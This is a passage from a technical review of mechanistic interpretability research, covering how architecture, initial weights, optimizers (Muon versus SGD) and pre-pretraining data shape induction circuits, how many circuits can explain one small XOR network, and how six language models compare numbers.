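In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues traced the induction circuit in the same Mamba with path patching, which replaces an activation but lets the change spread only along chosen connections. The convolution in layer 17 combined the two tokens of a pair, and the state space part stored the result one position later. This agrees with the reanalysis of small Mamba models on artificial lookup tasks and extends it to a model trained on ordinary text. They conclude that the two architectures use the same induction algorithm, but they did not measure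 how similar the circuits are.

### Initial weights

A network's inductive bias also depends on the weights it starts from. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning to train 430 small models of four types. Meta-learning adjusts a model's starting weights over many small tasks until the model can learn a new task in a single training step on a few examples.

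In one experiment, the models had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets after five examples of each, where guessing would score 5%:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 training steps | Learned start, one step | Learned start, practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
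| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

From a random start, the convolutional network was 62 points ahead of the transformer. Learned starting weights cut the gap to 5 points, but only to 34 when the practice alphabets were less varied. The LSTM did poorly throughout. Learned starting weights brought all four architectures within about one point of each other on an easier task, which was to learn logical rules from ten labelled pictures. Every architecture failed badly on a harder arithmetic task when the divisors were far outside the practice range.

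Bencomo and colleagues also let the method learn a separate step size for each weight, so their results are not due to the starting weights alone. They did not look for circuits either. Still, their results suggest that much of what looks like an architecture's bias is the bias of that architecture with random initial weights. The distinction may not matter much in practice for language models, which normally start from random weights.

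### The optimizer

Two optimizers can lead the same network to different solutions with the same training loss. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared Muon with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD learns strong patterns first, because they produce larger updates. Muon rescales each update so that all its independent directions have the same strength, which makes the network learn strong and weak patterns together.

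The paper's clearest example is a linear network with seven input encoders, seven output decoders and a shared layer between them. All the encoders and decoders handle the same simple mapping of four items, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 possible encoder-decoder pairings. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the same training data perfectly, but they produced different shared layers. With SGD, the layer learned a single rank-4 mapping that also worked for the other 35 pairings. With simplified Muon, the layer had a higher rank and memorised the training pairings, so it did poorly on the rest.

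Something similar may happen in attention. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear version, gradient descent learns heads one at a time, as Zhang, Saxe and Latham had described, while simplified Muon learns them all together. They also found that a two-layer softmax transformer extrapolated to related new data when trained with SGD but not with Muon.

Muon can also do better than SGD. In another test, each image of a handwritten digit contained one pixel that revealed the answer. SGD learned to recognise the digit itself better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. It's unclear how well these results apply to large language models, which developers mostly train with Adam variants or Muon rather than plain SGD.

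### A head start that fades

Data can also give a model a bias. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on one corpus before its main training on another. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) pre-pretrained 127-million-parameter Llama models on English, German or Turkish text, sequences of part-of-speech tags, or artificial strings of brackets. Before the main training on English, they reset the tokenizer, the token vectors and the output matrix, so only the layers between the token vectors and the output matrix carried over.

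After 10 million words of main training, the best model that started with English had 45% lower perplexity than one that started from random weights. After 300 million words, the gap was only about 1%. Models that started with German and Turkish had early benefits of 35% and 37%, so most of the head start did not come from knowledge of English.

In a longer run, the advantage peaked while only the pre-pretrained model had induction heads. It then shrank as the other model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. To test whether the circuit caused the head start, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the pre-pretrained model into a random one, which they call grafting. They then measured how much of the full benefit remained after 30 million words:

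| What the random model received | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Hand-built induction circuit | 102% |

Resetting the same induction circuit in the pre-pretrained model left only 6% of the benefit. The researchers designed the hand-built version from statistics they measured in that model, without copying any weights. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the circuit's function produced the benefit. However, the graft is fairly large because it includes the whole first layer. The study also covers only one architecture and measures only perplexity.

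Some biases faded more slowly than others. One model that started with brackets had no early induction heads, but its perplexity was still 3% below the baseline after 300 million words. Fittschen and colleagues did not investigate why.

### When should an architectural advantage last?

Like the graft, a smeared key or short convolution makes induction available early. If that is all it does, its benefit should fade once an ordinary transformer forms induction heads. In that case, a small experiment could make the feature look much more valuable than it would be in a large model.

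However, training can overwrite initial weights but can't change the architecture. An architectural advantage should last if any of these conditions holds:

- The rival design can't express the circuit at a realistic size. For instance, no amount of training lets a fixed-state model copy random text that exceeds its memory.
- The rival can express the circuit, but the training data rarely reward it. More text of the same kind may then help very little.
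- The rival has learned another solution that leaves little training signal for the circuit, as memorisation can do to induction.
- The feature keeps saving resources after the circuit has formed. If a convolution ties keys to values, for example, the attention heads that would have done so are free for other work.

Allen-Zhu's results suggest that some advantages last. After a trillion tokens, the 8B transformer with Canon layers still had clearly lower perplexity than the plain one, though their positional encodings also differed. Ordinary transformers form induction heads long before a trillion tokens, so forming them earlier probably can't explain the whole gain. Comparing designs at several training lengths, as Fittschen and colleagues did for pre-pretraining, would show whether an advantage is fading.

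### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Claims about circuits also depend on how researchers find them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fitted their activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. One explanation might be "A or B, but not both", and another "A without B, or B without A", which always gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

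Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that carried each algorithm's intermediate values, and tested each match with activation patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network trained on handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so it's hard to predict how many explanations they would allow.

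This weakens some claims that two architectures differ. If a search finds one circuit in a transformer and another in Mamba, each model may also contain the other's circuit, or something close to it. A baseline therefore has to cover variation within one model as well as between training runs. Fittschen and colleagues trained three transformers with the same initial weights in the layers but different token vectors, tokenizers and data order. The three had no induction heads in the same positions, so a comparison by location would have counted their induction heads as three different circuits.

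Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit work by itself. Also requiring the full model to fail without it would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits. The existence of several possible circuits is also less of a problem for direct interventions than for circuit diagrams. If restoring the value's position repairs a transformer's answer but not Mamba's, that difference is real, even if several circuits could explain it. The explanation can still be wrong, as it was when patching between Mamba's layers made induction look like direct retrieval.

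### Comparing numbers in six models

Both measurement and training data complicate a recent claim that circuits differ between model families. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six transformers questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All of them answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers then swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, and restored the output of one attention head at a time from the original run. The table shows how much of the original preference between "Yes" and "No" the two most effective heads recovered:

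| Model | Strongest head | Second-strongest head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 7% |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models compute the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head matters about as much as Qwen2.5-7B's and has a larger lead over the model's second-strongest head.

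The case for Llama therefore relies on another test, in which the researchers plotted the residual stream along the two directions where it varied most. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts separated only after the layer with the important heads. In Llama, they had separated by layer 13, two layers before its strongest head. But the residual stream can carry information outside those two directions, so the Qwen models may also have computed the answer earlier than the plots suggest.

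Even if the difference is real, architecture may not be the cause, because these families, like Pythia and Qwen2.5, differ in their data and training. Training one of these designs on two corpora would show whether data alone can move the comparison from a few heads to many.
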